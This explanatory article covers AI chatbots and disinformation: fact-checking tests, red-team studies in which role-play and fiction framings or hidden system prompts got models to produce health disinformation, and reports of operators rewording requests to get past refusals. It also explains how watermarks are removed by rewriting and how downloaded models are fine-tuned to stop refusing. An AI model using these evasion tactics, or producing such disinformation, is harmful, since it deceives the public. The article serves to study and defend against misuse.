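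Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Without outside sources, the models scored about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Step-by-step reasoning and web search helped little, while selected, reliable evidence helped much more. This is a reason for companies to connect an assistant to a small, well-maintained collection of sources rather than let it search the whole web.

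Chatbots can find reliable evidence only after someone has written it, but fact-checkers need time to investigate a claim, and people ask about it most while it is new. A company can respond faster when the falsehood concerns its own products, because it already knows the facts. It can publish a dated correction on its website in each language its customers use, so that its own assistant and other chatbots can find it.

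## Users who ask for disinformation

Better sources and groundedness checks help users who want true answers, but some users want false information. Someone may ask a chatbot for a news report about a chemical leak that never happened, then post it as real. A warning in the answer does little good because the user can delete it before posting the report, and the people it deceives never see the conversation.

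### Why these requests are hard to recognise

Suppose three people ask for a newspaper article about poisoned tap water. One is writing a novel, another is preparing an emergency exercise for a town council, and the third wants to frighten the neighbours. All three might receive the same article. A filter that checks only the prompt and the answer cannot distinguish between these users, because the harm depends on what each person does with the text later.

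Propaganda also doesn't have to contain a false claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. The posts were deceptive because they seemed to come from ordinary citizens.

Even plainly false claims can get past a safety filter if they sound professional. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites a 2026 study of 20 models in which filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones written in clinical language.

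### Tests of refusals

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) tested whether someone could turn a commercial model into a chatbot that gives false health advice. The researchers used system prompts, which the chatbot's users would not see, to instruct Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok Beta, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give such advice. They then asked each model ten health questions twice, including whether sunscreen causes skin cancer.

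Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four of the five models gave disinformation every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it in 8 of its 20 answers. All five models are now old.

In a newer study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six consumer chatbots in November 2025. A third of the requests were direct, a third gave the model a role to play and a third asked for fiction. The table shows how often each chatbot produced disinformation.

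| Service and model | Direct | Role | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

A test with only direct requests would have rated Gemini as highly as ChatGPT and Claude. Copilot did much worse than ChatGPT. Both used OpenAI models, which suggests that a service's own settings matter, but the models were different versions. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so safeguards can also get worse over time.

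Even with no failures in 90 requests, the true failure rate could be about 4%, and a determined user would keep trying new wording. The researchers also sent no legitimate requests, so they did not measure how often ChatGPT and Claude would refuse one from, for example, a novelist. They counted a story as disinformation if it presented a false health claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer. False health claims do often spread as stories, though a novelist might reasonably object to that rule.

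### Usage policies and refusals

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using its models for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which a group of accounts hides who is behind it. Because the rule concerns conduct, Anthropic can ban someone who runs a hundred accounts posing as ordinary citizens without proving that each post is false. However, a policy alone does not prevent misuse. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Russian operators have repeatedly reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

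Developers also train models to refuse requests that break the policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

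Operators can also change a request that the model refuses. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to write material that named real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Another operator, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, was building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia and negotiated milder wording when Claude refused. Refusals keep some of the most harmful material from operators but seldom end an operation.

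### Screening custom assistants

Some companies let customers publish their own versions of a chatbot. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports that assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store gave false health answers 97% of the time in the *Annals* study. This figure can't be applied to the whole store, because many of its assistants have nothing to do with health, but it shows that harmful ones had been available to the public.

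Before listing an assistant, a store can read its system prompt and ask it questions with well-established answers. It should repeat the test whenever the owner changes the prompt, since a harmless assistant could become harmful after approval. Someone who builds a chatbot on their own website avoids the store, so the model's supplier has to detect the misuse from the system prompt or the traffic.

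### Finding accounts that work together

The pattern across many posts can reveal a campaign even though a single post may look harmless. Anthropic banned an account belonging to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write for about 70 fake local news sites. The prompts all specified the same output format, and the sites shared hosting. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

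An AI company can sometimes notice a campaign before anything is published, whereas a social network usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. But the AI company cannot follow the text after it leaves the chatbot, so it needs help from others. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender, and OpenAI began investigating another campaign after a lead from Meta. This sharing is valuable because an operator banned by one company may move to another.

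Pattern detection can also produce false alarms, because legitimate marketing teams write posts in batches. A company should look for further signs of deception, such as invented authors or instructions to hide who is behind the posts, before banning an account.

### What the operations achieved

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6, for the greatest impact. The table shows five campaigns they reported in 2026.

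| Campaign | Main use of the model | How the company found it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | Batches of posts that seemed spontaneous | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| 70 fake local news sites (Anthropic) | Writing articles and rewriting real news with a political slant | Its own investigations | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed research body (OpenAI) | Posts promoting its website | Investigation of AI-generated posts | Low 3 |
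| Pro-Russian articles in Africa (OpenAI) | Articles and social media posts | Lead from Meta | Low 4 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Tip from outside researchers | 4 |

Disinformation campaigns often used the language model for only a small part of their work. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the Burke Institute's website carried articles under the names of well-known scholars, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. The campaign used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles.

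In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first Category 5 campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

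An Iranian campaign in the same report placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers, while the campaign's own social media comments attracted little attention.

These cases cannot show how common such campaigns are or how often they succeed. Anthropic states that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The companies themselves also rate the campaigns, and their ratings cover only campaigns that have been discovered.

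### Statistical watermarks

If a falsehood does get out, a mark in the text could help others recognise that a model wrote it. A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software adds the pattern as the model writes:

1. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random and changes with the previous token.
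2. It adds a small number, δ, to the model's score for every green token. If green tokens had 50% of the probability, a δ of 0.85 raises their share to 70%.
3. The model chooses a token as usual. It can still choose a red one, so the text need not sound strange.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. With lists of equal size, about half the tokens in an unmarked text should be green. If G of the T tokens are green, the detector calculates

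z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text of 200 tokens, 140 of them green, has a z-score of about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts of that length would score as high, so the text almost certainly carries the watermark.

The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, z is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many green tokens. This is a serious weakness because many disinformation campaigns consist of short comments.

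Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, about 50 of the 100 new tokens will be green by chance, and the total falls from 140 to about 120. A detector that flagged every text with at least 120 green tokens would also flag around 0.3% of unmarked texts, or some 3,000 per million. A full rewrite or a translation can remove the watermark. The method also works poorly on quotations and other predictable text, where a small change in the scores rarely changes the next word.

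### Signed provenance records

A provenance record gives details of a file's origin, such as the program that made it and the date it was made. The software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the record and the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The industry standard C2PA defines such records.

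A signature works for a text of any length and, unlike a watermark, doesn't depend on a statistical estimate. But the signed record is separate from the text and is lost when someone copies the words into a new post, so a missing record proves nothing. Signed records are more useful to honest publishers, such as a newspaper that wants readers to recognise its real articles. Even then, the signature confirms only who issued the article, not whether it is true.

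### Labelling duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market since 2 August 2026 must comply from that date. For older systems, the deadline is 2 December 2026.

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that, from 2 August 2026, organisations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Content in circulation before that date does not need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where possible.

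People running a covert campaign will not disclose their use of AI, so a duty on providers to mark their models' output is more promising than one that relies on users' honesty. The mark still has to survive editing and copying. A label can also mislead readers who take it as a sign of falsehood, since whether a model wrote an article does not determine whether it is true.

### Models that run without their maker's checks

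The main limit on all these guardrails is that people can download the weights of some models and run them on their own computers. The maker then has no account to ban and no prompts to monitor. A user with enough skill can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or switch off the software that adds a watermark. The Chinese operation that targeted Takaichi was part of a larger effort that used locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, according to the user's reports to ChatGPT.

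Downloadable models may also refuse less in the first place. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly all the medical disinformation the researchers requested. However, GPT-4o, accessed through Copilot, also produced it in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of attempts. A hosted model therefore isn't necessarily much safer, although its supplier can detect misuse and improve the safeguards.

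### Writing and distribution

The availability of these models matters less if finding an audience is harder than writing the text. OpenAI found good evidence for this in a campaign linked to Rybar, a Russian network. An operator used one prompt to generate seven posts, and six appeared on different X accounts. The most popular post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a small sample, but because they came from the same prompt, the difference in views is more likely to reflect the accounts than the writing.

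AI can help with distribution too. The operator that targeted Malaysia used Claude to build software that managed about a thousand fake accounts, although Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had reached authentic communities. A false article that few people read may still reach others if a chatbot finds it in a search. AI's ability to produce such articles at low cost could therefore become more important as people get more of their news from chatbots.

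For now, social networks and editors can stop much disinformation without knowing how it was written. In the African campaign, news websites published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university's library and found no trace of him. An editor could have made the same searches before publishing.
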